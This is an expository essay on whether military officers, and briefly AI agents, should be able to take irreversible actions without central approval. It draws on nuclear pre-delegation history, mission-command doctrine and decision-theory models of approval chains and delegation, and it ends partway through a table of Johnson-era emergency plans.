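# Whether subordinates, human or automated, should be able to take irreversible action without central approval

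## The question, and the ideas needed to discuss it

Every armed force, and lately every firm that lets software act on its behalf, has to decide whether a subordinate may do something irreversible without first asking the centre. For example, an officer in charge of nuclear missiles may lose contact with the capital and believe that an attack is under way. The silence could mean that the government is dead or that a cable has failed. If he fires and there was no attack, he has started a nuclear war, but if he waits and the attack is real, the enemy may destroy his missiles on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. Arrangements that his superiors made long before determine what he is allowed to do and what he is physically able to do.

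An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. This depends on the circumstances as well as the act itself. Deleting a database, for example, is irreversible if it was the only copy but just a nuisance if there is a backup.

Ordinary delegation works because somebody can correct a bad decision afterwards. If a branch manager orders too much stock, head office can see the figures, return the goods and take away his authority to buy. Because head office controls him mostly through later review, it needs to approve very little in advance. Review of an irreversible action can still lead to punishment or teach a lesson, but it can't repair the harm. Any control meant to prevent that harm has to come before the action, through the choice of subordinate, the wording of the instructions or a lock on a weapon.

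Central approval is the strictest kind of earlier control. It requires the highest responsible authority to decide on the particular action before anyone takes it. This guards against wrongful action (acting when one should not) but makes missed action (failing to act when one should) more likely, because approval takes time and communications may fail. A missed action can be just as final as a wrongful one. An officer who loses his missiles by waiting too long cannot get them back, so "when in doubt, do nothing" is not a safe rule for him.

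### Authority, ability and permission in advance

Delegation means giving a subordinate the right to decide, not merely the task of carrying out a decision. A missile crew that launches on the president's order has decided nothing, although it physically controls the weapon. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) therefore separate authority from ability in *Pressing the Button*, a comparison of how nuclear-armed states would order a launch. Authority is legal or political permission to act, and ability is the physical means. A president has authority but needs a chain of people to fire anything, while a crew with an unlocked warhead has ability but no authority. They find that in most if not all nuclear-armed countries, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability.

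Many nuclear controls exist to manage that gap. The two-person rule divides the ability to act, so that no officer can complete a step alone. Authentication codes prove that whoever gives the order has the right to give it, while enabling codes unlock the weapon. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the enabling code.

Pre-delegation is a middle course between approving each action and leaving the subordinate free. Superiors grant authority in advance, but it takes effect only under stated conditions, such as loss of contact during an attack. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders this kind of authority over nuclear weapons in 1957, but the practice is much older. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) that for centuries naval commanders sailed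 with orders that covered what they should do once out of reach of home.

Pre-delegation is easy to confuse with succession and devolution, two other ways of dealing with the death of a leader. Succession passes the whole office to the next official in line. Devolution passes military command down a list of defence officials and officers. Under pre-delegation, the leader keeps the office and gives subordinates one conditional permission. Feaver and Geers prefer it to either alternative for the United States, partly because the civilians in the line of succession might die together or know nothing of the war plans, and partly because devolution could produce "multiple presidents" if communications with a lost leader were restored and then failed again. A president who has only pre-delegated can take back command once communications are restored, at least in theory.

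Pre-delegation is for cases in which nobody can reach the capital, so a lock whose code stays in the capital would defeat its purpose. The commander must therefore already hold everything that a valid launch order requires. But as Feaver and Geers observe, this also lets him make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. The conditions on pre-delegation limit his authority but not his ability to launch, so they work only if he keeps to them.

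Writing the conditions is hard too. Narrow conditions may not fit an emergency that nobody foresaw, while loose ones require the commander to interpret them, and few governments want a nuclear launch to depend on an officer's interpretation. Someone must also decide how far down the ranks the permission goes and what ends it.

The same choice arises in software, on a smaller scale and much more often. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Under per-action approval, a person must approve each action the agent proposes before it runs. The alternative is to set a scope and let the agent work within it. Scope, for people as well as machines, is the set of actions that a superior has authorised a subordinate or agent to take and the targets they may act on.

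### The always/never problem

Governments want nuclear weapons to always work when an authorized person orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem. Researchers call the "always" side positive control and the "never" side negative control, and Narang (2020) describes a state's command system as a balance between them.

The demands conflict because measures that serve one can undermine the other. A lock, a second key-holder or a warhead in a separate building makes unauthorised use harder, but each also adds something that can be missing when a proper order arrives. The result would be a missed action, which is a failure of "always". Copying codes to more bases or keeping weapons assembled helps a force survive a surprise attack, but it also gives more people the chance to use a weapon wrongly, which would be a failure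 of "never". Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones, and call the result a trilemma.

Feaver and Geers doubt that better communications can remove the need for pre-delegation, which gives officers permission in advance to act without consulting the capital. An officer who could always reach the capital wouldn't need that permission. But they argue that hardening the networks against every worst case would cost too much, even if engineers knew how to do it, while pre-delegation costs almost nothing by comparison. That low cost probably explains much of its appeal.

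Where a state keeps the ability to act shows how it has settled the problem. *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Feaver, 1992) proposed a general framework for reasoning about new nuclear states when outsiders had little reliable data on their arrangements. In the terms now standard in that discussion, assertive control keeps the ability to act with the centre, and delegative control gives it to subordinates. President Harry Truman used an extreme form of assertive control in the first years of the nuclear age. According to *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019), he kept hold of the decision by leaving the weapons with a civilian agency instead of giving them to the military.

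Assertive control is vulnerable to decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leadership so that its forces cannot respond. If only a handful of people hold the codes, an enemy need only reach them. A government therefore has a reason to move towards delegative control when it fears decapitation, and back towards assertive control when it fears its own officers. Lewis and Tertrais describe states shifting between the two over time, as civil-military relations and the urgency of a response change.

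Vipin Narang, who studies regional nuclear powers, thinks that classifying states as either assertive or delegative has held the subject back. In *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), a discussion from the Institute for Security and Technology, he argues that every nuclear state cedes the ability to use its weapons at some point, whether or not it also cedes the authority, and that states differ in when they do so. If he is right, a force that looks assertive in peacetime may be delegative a few days into a war, and a description of its peacetime habits omits the most important part of its behavior.

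### Mission command, and what it holds back

Nuclear planners start from central control and ask what exceptions to allow. For about two centuries, armies have started from delegation instead, under a doctrine known as mission command, in which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it.

The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) begins its history with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers concluded that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster to a threat or an opening if he could decide for himself. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, turned this into a method. He held that orders should give the objective and little else, because no plan reliably outlasts the first meeting with the enemy's main force. Moltke also wrote that a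 top commander who intervenes in details takes over other people's work and piles up more tasks than he can perform. After wars with Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote the method, *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

Current U.S. Army doctrine requires initiative rather than merely allowing it. A subordinate whose orders no longer fit the situation should report and recommend a course if there is time. If he cannot reach his commander, or an opportunity is about to vanish, he must depart from his orders. If he is unsure whether to call or act, he should act, as long as he stays within the commander's intent, the short statement of what the operation is for. The manual also reprints a statement from the Army's 1941 regulations that inaction deserves harsher censure than an error of judgment. The Army thus treats missed action, in the vocabulary above, as usually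 the worse mistake.

Its example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones, and small bands of them attacked the nearest enemy positions instead of hiding or regrouping. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the actual figure. The small size of each band helps the argument, because one misjudged ambush would have been a disaster for the men in it but could hardly have lost the campaign.

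NATO, which made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022, takes a similar view of speed. Its capstone doctrine, *AJP-01* (2022), states that acting quickly is often less risky than waiting for more information, and that commanders should tolerate mistakes, "albeit at a reasonable level".

Neither doctrine delegates every decision. The U.S. Army tells commanders to identify the decisions that only they can make, and to tighten control when the risk is high, the law or ethics are unclear, or many units must move together. Commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility. In NATO, the strategic level often keeps command of scarce or politically sensitive capabilities, and a nation's highest political level may keep control of its space and cyber capabilities. Political leaders also restrict targets and types of weapon, and may do so to avoid escalation.

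These doctrines require central approval for decisions whose effects would spread beyond the battle, into the course of the war or the politics around it. They do not require it for every irreversible action. No army expects a rifleman to get approval from the capital before he shoots someone. The contested cases tend to be both irreversible and far-reaching.

The centre controls everyday force mainly through rules of engagement, which are standing orders on when and against whom a force may use its weapons. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, authorises these rules when it approves an operation's plan. A commander at any level may ask for a change, but only the Council can grant one. The rules do not limit the right of individuals and units to defend themselves, although member countries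 interpret that right differently, and some do not let their troops use deadly force to protect property. Rules of engagement amount to pre-delegation for ordinary weapons, because the Council decides once, in general terms, and the soldier judges whether those terms apply.

Armies may not practise mission command as fully as their doctrine describes. While the Army was rewriting its manual, General Stephen Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". *Multinational Mission Command* (2025), a study based on 33 interviews with senior NATO leaders, examines a similar gap between doctrine and practice in the alliance.

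### The case for delegation and the case against

One argument for delegation is speed, since an attack may be over before the capital replies. Another is that the person on the spot often knows things that the centre does not, and cannot always report them in time. A third is that if subordinates can act after their leaders are dead or out of reach, decapitation no longer disarms the country, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to attempt it.

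But a subordinate on the spot sees only part of the situation and may mistake a broken communications line for the destruction of the government. Subordinates may also have different aims from their superiors. Feaver and Geers note that officers may want to use weapons before they lose them, where civilians might accept the loss to keep a war from growing. Delegation also raises a question of legitimacy, since Wellerstein describes a norm that developed over the twentieth century that using nuclear weapons is a political decision and does not belong to whoever has physical access to them. Finally, a centre that has delegated the ability to act may be unable to stop what follows. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even when neither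 side has crossed an established red line.

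## What decision theory says about delegating irreversible acts

Economists and strategists have turned several of these arguments into small mathematical models. Most are about investment projects, undeveloped land or company managers, but they apply to any choice between letting a subordinate act and requiring approval first. Their conclusions can conflict because each model includes only one consideration.

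### Adding approvers

The simplest case is a group of people who want the same thing but sometimes misjudge. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways such a group can approve proposals. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if the first person approves it and then the second does too. A missile that needs two officers to turn their keys works this way. In a polyarchy, either person can approve a proposal alone, so one person can still approve what the other has rejected, as when several commanders may each fire on their own judgment.

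If each person approves a given kind of proposal with probability p, a chain of n approvers lets it through with probability pⁿ, while n people who can each act alone let it through with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gave these general formulas and added committees, which act once a set number of members agree. Suppose each person approves 90% of justified actions and 10% of unjustified ones, and that their errors are independent:

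| Who must approve | Unjustified actions that go ahead | Justified actions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Either of two | 19% | 1% |
| Any of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Each approver added to the chain reduces wrongful actions but causes more warranted ones to be missed, while each additional person allowed to act alone has the opposite effect.

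A hierarchy and a polyarchy give the same answer whenever two people agree, so the choice between them depends on what should happen when the two disagree. In the discussion paper that preceded their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show that the whole difference in value comes from these split verdicts. With the error rates above, a split verdict is equally likely (18%) whether or not the action is justified. If only one alarm in a hundred is a real attack, false alarms therefore produce 99 times as many split verdicts as real attacks do. Requiring both officers to agree is then right unless a missed action does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

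The committee in the last row makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single person. Adding people can therefore improve a decision without trading one kind of error for the other, provided that no one person can force or block it. Sah and Stiglitz find that the number of votes required should rise as the share of bad proposals rises. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. But committee members have to be able to communicate with each other, and every member has to examine every proposal. A chain of approvers saves some of that work, since a rejection at the bottom ends the review. But if each step takes time, the chain has the longest delays of the three, which is a serious drawback when missiles may arrive within minutes.

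These results assume that people's error rates stay the same whatever the arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz also work out what happens when people adjust to the arrangement. Somebody who can act alone has reason to be stricter, because nobody will recheck him and because others have already turned down some of the proposals that reach him. If his decision will be checked, he can be more lenient. Once Sah and Stiglitz allow for this, they can no longer say in general that a hierarchy stops more bad projects. An extra approver may add less safety than the table shows if the people below him start to rely on him.

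The default also matters because communications can fail. Letting an action go ahead unless both officers veto it is logically the same as letting either officer approve it, but a lost veto lets the action proceed, whereas a lost approval stops it.

### Several people who can each act alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine groups in which any member can act for everyone. All the members want the common good, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value is positive. If the action is harmful and each of n members independently has a chance q of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When nq is small, this is close to nq, so doubling the number of commanders who may fire roughly doubles the risk of a wrongful launch.

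The unilateralist's curse arises because the most optimistic person decides for the group, and his estimate is likely to be too high even if the average estimate is right. This can happen even when no one is reckless, selfish or biased. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one. With four people, the chance that someone takes the harmful action is about one half. The paper also cites Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

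Requiring unanimous approval protects against the unilateralist's curse but creates the reverse problem. If any one of n people can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and too many good actions fail. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the curse and mention the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends a principle of conformity, under which people who can each take the same action alone should do so less often, by just enough to cancel the bias. If they have time, they can pool their information. They can also correct their own estimates by asking what the action is probably worth given that everyone else with the same power has declined to take it. In a simple version of the model, the only person with the power to act should do so whenever his estimate is above zero, but each of two people should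 require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. Or they can follow a rule about who decides, such as central approval, while keeping their own opinion, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

One of their suggestions would work even for a commander who cannot reach anybody. He should act only if he thinks most of the others who hold the same authority would vote to act. He may misjudge them, but the exercise should still restrain him if he knows he is more alarmed than his colleagues.

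Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Much of what people now regard as progress came from similar mavericks. A forum reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, the principle depends on how much deference a group already has. That is a reason to doubt it as a general rule for scientists or officials, but a weaker reason to doubt it for nuclear weapons, where one mistaken unilateral act could outweigh any number of useful ones.

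### People and programs that err together

The formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ holds only if the errors are independent. Identical copies of a program, given identical inputs, make the same mistake at the same moment. If each of ten copies has a 0.1% chance of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one does is still 0.1%, compared with about 1% for ten independent people, but if one copy acts wrongly, all ten do.

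Whether ten copies of one automated system are safer than ten independent officers depends on how the harm adds up. If a single launch would start a war, ten simultaneous launches may not be much worse than one, and the copies are safer. If each copy can delete a different customer's database, the expected number of deletions is the same either way, but the copies' deletions all come at once, and a company that could recover from one might not survive ten.

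Correlated errors also weaken the protection that a chain of approvers provides. Two independent reviewers who each approve one in a thousand wrongful actions would together pass one in a million, but two copies of a program with that error rate would still pass one in a thousand, as many as a single copy.

Errors usually lie between these extremes. Copies of a program may receive different inputs or include some randomness, and different people may share a faulty radar feed or the same training. A designer therefore has to consider what the approvers or potential actors have in common, as well as how many there are.

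### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting and not acting, but often it is also possible to act later, once more is known. If one choice is irreversible and information may arrive later, the other choice has additional value because it keeps both possibilities open. Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached this conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a study of the development of wild land, and the French economist Claude Henry reached it independently in the same year. Economists call this additional value the quasi-option value, and it does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

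Suppose an irreversible action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise, both measured against never acting. Acting now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the decision-maker could first learn which case he is in, he would act only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Learning first therefore adds 3, even though acting immediately is already better than never acting.

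He may lose the opportunity by waiting. If the chance of that is d, waiting is worth 7(1 − d), which exceeds 4 as long as d is below 3/7, or about 43%. Asking the centre for approval is one way of waiting for information, so d here is the chance that the answer comes too late. It may be close to zero for a strike that could as easily take place tomorrow, in which case asking is clearly right, but close to one for missiles that an incoming attack will destroy within ten minutes.

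The limit depends on the numbers. If the centre's answer is wrong a tenth of the time in either direction, waiting is worth only 6(1 − d), and the decision-maker should accept at most a one-in-three chance of losing the opportunity. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 10, acting now is worth −23, and waiting is better however likely the opportunity is to vanish, because losing it only means that nothing is done.

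Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. If people can learn only by taking a first step, waiting brings them no information, and the case for it weakens or disappears. If there is nothing more to learn, waiting has no informational value. The OECD therefore lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. An officer who has lost contact with a centre that no longer exists will learn nothing from it by waiting, but he might learn from other sources whether the attack was real.

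Later economists found that the result can fail when the choice is a matter of degree, not all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it still holds more widely than most had recognised, though there are exceptions, for example when decision-makers are very unwilling to trade present benefits for later ones. A yes-or-no choice, such as whether to launch, is closer to the original setting. The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine should let a person stop it, builds on a similar idea about the value of asking.

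### Local knowledge and different aims

In the models above, everyone has the same aim. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) asks how much freedom a superior should give a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares letting the subordinate decide with asking the subordinate for a report and then deciding centrally.

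In the standard example, which economists call the uniform-quadratic case, the right response is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the subordinate can see it. The centre's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the right one, so being off by 0.2 is four times as bad as being off by 0.1. The subordinate wants a response larger than the right one by a fixed amount, called the bias.

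With a bias of 0.1, a subordinate who decides for himself overshoots by 0.1 every time, and the centre loses 0.01. If the centre asks for a report instead, it cannot believe a precise one, because he has a reason to exaggerate. He can credibly say only whether the right response is below or above 0.3, and the centre then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. The dividing line is at 0.3 because a subordinate who sees that value wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, and so has no reason to lie. The centre's average loss is about 0.031, three times as much as under delegation, because the information missing from the report hurts it more than the subordinate's bias would.

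As the bias grows, reports become less informative, and from 0.25 upwards they carry no information. The centre can then only choose 0.5, for an average loss of about 0.083. Full delegation remains better until the bias reaches about 0.29. The centre should therefore take the decision back only when its aims and the subordinate's differ so much that the subordinate's reports are useless to it.

Limiting the subordinate's choices reduces the loss further. In the same example, the centre does best to let him choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 minus his bias. This cuts the loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087 when the bias is 0.1, and from about 0.084 to 0.052 when it is 0.29, well below what the centre would lose by deciding alone. Delegating within a ceiling remains better than deciding centrally until the bias reaches one half. This is a good argument for mission command, and for setting a scope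 instead of choosing between total freedom and none.

The argument is much weaker when the decision could be catastrophic. The square of a distance grows smoothly and can never exceed 1 in this example, so no single error is ruinous and a small bias always does small harm. But suppose that overshooting the right response by more than 0.05 starts a war. A subordinate who overshoots by 0.1 then starts one every time, if his preferences stay the same. A centre that knows nothing and always chooses 0 never starts one, although it performs badly by the original measure, with an average loss of a third. With a threshold like this, the centre needs to know how often someone will cross it, and an average of squared distances is a poor guide to that.

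The example also leaves out mistakes, because the subordinate knows exactly what the right response is and differs from the centre only in what he wants. An officer in a silent bunker cannot see whether an attack is under way, and his choice is between firing and not firing, with little in between.

### Delegation as a commitment

Each of these models assumes that the outside world doesn't react to how a government arranges its decisions, but an enemy does. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose. Waiting is valuable because it keeps options open, but when an opponent is watching, the option to back down may invite an attack.

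Delegating the authority to retaliate can deter a decapitation strike. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 by destroying a government if no one retaliated, and would lose 90 if someone did. He attacks only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If only a few people in the capital can order retaliation, he may put the chance at 5% and attack. If local commanders can retaliate without orders from the capital, he may put it at 50% and not attack.

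Only the enemy's belief enters into this calculation. If the government delegates in secret and the enemy still believes that the chance of retaliation is 5%, he attacks, and the commanders retaliate. The government has run the risk of wrongful action without deterring the attack. Delegation deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it and believes that the commanders would use their authority.

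Schelling saw that openly giving authority to an officer with known motives can make a threat believable, even if his superiors might be unwilling to carry it out. A subordinate who wants to do more than the centre wants causes losses in the uniform-quadratic example, but he can be an asset in deterrence, because retaliation after the capital has been destroyed may achieve nothing that a calm government would want.

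Delegation deters only an enemy who calculates and is well informed. It cannot prevent a radar failure or a cut cable, and it is most dangerous in those cases. It may also alarm an enemy who learns of it, since he has to fear every commander's judgment as well as the government's. In a crisis, that could make him more inclined to strike first.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how these considerations combine. A country goes through many crises in which it might be under nuclear attack. In 1% of them the attack is real, and in 20% of the real attacks the centre loses contact with its forces. Each of the country's ten commanders has an independent 0.1% chance of mistaking each false alarm for a real attack. For simplicity, the centre never errs and the commanders never miss a real attack.

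Suppose 1% of crises are real attacks and the rest are false alarms. If only the centre can order a launch, and it fails to respond to 20% of attacks, the country never launches wrongly but fails to respond in 1% × 20% = 0.2% of crises. If each of ten commanders can launch whenever they see fit, the country never misses an attack. But if each has a 0.1% chance of launching mistakenly in a false alarm, at least one does so in 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%, of false alarms, which is about 0.99% of all crises. That is about five times 0.2%, so open delegation is better only if failing to respond to an attack is at least roughly five times as bad as a wrongful launch.

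Now suppose the commanders have authority only when they have lost contact with the centre, and contact also fails in 2% of false alarms. They still respond to every real attack, but wrongful launches fall to 2% of their previous number.

| Arrangement | Missed actions, as a share of crises | Wrongful actions, as a share of crises | Cost of a missed action at which delegation breaks even, relative to a wrongful one |
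|---|---|---|---|
| Central approval only | 0.2% | 0 | – |
| Open delegation | 0 | 0.99% | 4.9 |
| Open delegation, commanders all err together | 0 | 0.10% | 0.5 |
| Delegation only when contact is lost | 0 | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| The same, with a 1% error rate once contact is lost | 0 | 0.19% | 0.95 |

The condition makes delegation fifty times easier to justify. Even if a missed action is only a tenth as harmful as a wrongful one, conditional delegation prevents roughly as much expected harm as it causes. This arithmetic underlies pre-delegation, and it assumes that the commanders respect the condition even though they can launch when it hasn't been met.

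The last row of the table may be more realistic than the one above it. A commander who has lost contact is likely to be frightened and will probably treat the silence as evidence of an attack. It is weaker evidence than he might think. Contact fails in 0.2% of crises because of a real attack and in 1.98% for other reasons, so the silence raises the chance of a real attack from 1% to only about 9%. If fear and silence together raise each commander's error rate from 0.1% to 1%, delegation breaks even only when the two errors are about equally harmful.

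The result is even more sensitive to how often attacks are real, a rate no government knows for nuclear attacks. If the attack is real in one crisis in 10,000 instead of one in 100, a missed action has to be about ten times as bad as a wrongful one to justify conditional delegation, and about 500 times as bad to justify open delegation.

The harm from a missed retaliation is also uncertain. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, firing back may save very few lives, whereas a wrongful launch starts a war that would not have happened otherwise. If so, the ratio is well below one, and conditional delegation is barely worth its risks, if at all. The case for it then has to rest on deterrence, the attacks that never happen because the enemy knows the commanders could respond. The example omits this benefit because it holds the number of real attacks fixed.

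## American commanders and nuclear weapons since 1957

American officers first received advance permission to use nuclear weapons so that they could shoot down bombers. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence. Existing antiaircraft weapons had trouble hitting fast, high-flying aircraft, and nuclear warheads didn't need to be accurate. The panel wanted to engage bombers far from their targets, which left little time to ask the president, so it recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

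The panel thought the danger to people on the ground would be slight. It estimated that all the air-defence warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon. Eisenhower gave the authority in April 1956, and by 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The Archive, a research organisation in Washington, has obtained the release of most of the documents on this subject.

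This part of the policy did not stay secret. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, the head of continental air defence, told a magazine that he could fire at a hostile aircraft without wiring Washington first, and few people objected.

### Extending the permission to retaliation

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider authorisation. It covered the defence of the United States against attack by air or sea, the defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. A draft from that February, which Wellerstein (2020) describes in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks and limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets. It also required them to report any use to the president at once.

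The authorisation could take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. This took more than two years, partly because the State Department was uneasy. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, two of its officials, Smith and Bowie (1957), advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, should have advance authority to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut it off from the president. But Dulles feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and might then restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces. His department also saw a political advantage in being able to say that the president kept control, though Dulles did not press the point.

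Other officials found problems in the wording. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, examined a draft in September 1958. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major American forces. But Lay pointed out in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that one of its examples was a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, although an attacker in the Middle East might be neither. And it let them strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which Lay thought could amount to retaliation if the commanders used long-range weapons.

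Eisenhower had similar worries. At a conference that December, he asked what a commander would do if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and whether he would decide he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. Eisenhower also recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that his advisers replied that the revised draft barred pursuit into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself had come under attack, and that each commander would get separate, more specific instructions.

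Eisenhower was also concerned about how far down the authority would go. The 1957 authorisation allowed it to reach the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. These included the commander of the Seventh Army, the main American ground force in Germany. By the December conference Eisenhower did not want that commander to receive the authority without specific presidential approval, according to the National Security Archive. He had said that summer that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He expected only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

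### What the 1959 instructions allowed

Eisenhower approved the instructions in 1959, and officials were still revising them in May 1960. The instructions went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. These officers became "authorizing commanders", who could release nuclear weapons when the situation was clearly too urgent to wait for a decision by the president or whoever was acting for him.

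Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that qualified for a predelegated nuclear response: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air or missile attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The attack did not always have to be nuclear. If Soviet and allied troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. This was in line with NATO's plans at the time to use nuclear weapons early in a major war in Europe, but it meant that an officer might decide to start a nuclear war.

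Retaliation for an attack on the United States had stricter conditions. The president was to order it himself unless he and the Defense Department could no longer communicate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* let the head of Strategic Air Command retaliate only if someone had authenticated the attack by procedures the president had approved and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs. He could retaliate only against the enemy identified as responsible.

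The Atlantic commander's version is more troubling because it let him assume that an attack on the United States had occurred once he had established that communication was impossible. He first had to work out in advance every possible way of communicating, and try them all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* remains heavily censored, so the missing pages may contain other tests. But the uncensored text allows him to treat silence as proof, whereas Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know in fact that a nuclear attack had taken place. As the earlier worked example showed, a lost connection is weak evidence of an attack. A thorough search for working channels would make it stronger, though nobody can say by how much.

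All of these commanders could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity", and had to respect any agreement with a country whose territory they used. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which made the order to take off reversible for some hours, unlike a missile launch.

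The limits depended on the commanders' judgment and good faith. Shortly before the instructions went out, Eisenhower asked Deputy Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates to meet the commanders in person and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the text. Some of the instructions are still secret, apparently because a Defense Department official objected in 2001 that they related to current war plans.

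### Kennedy, Johnson and the rigid response

Within days of President John F. Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that under the instructions, a subordinate who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president could start a nuclear holocaust on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

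During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, asked the Joint Chiefs whether he still had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives, but he told them that most of his Nike-Hercules antiaircraft missiles had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction around Florida, withdrawing part of his advance authority, but added that he could use nuclear weapons if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to an attack. A non-nuclear rule for the rest of the country would have left commanders at most Nike-Hercules sites there unable to fire at all.

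In January 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told colleagues that pre-delegation was not in the country's interest. He worried that a commander might mistake one accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he thought only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's instructions, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) recounts. Johnson approved the update, by then code-named Furtherance, which was "basically the same" as the original.

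Bundy summarised them for Johnson that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964):

| Emergency | Contact with the president | What commanders could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Unnecessary if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
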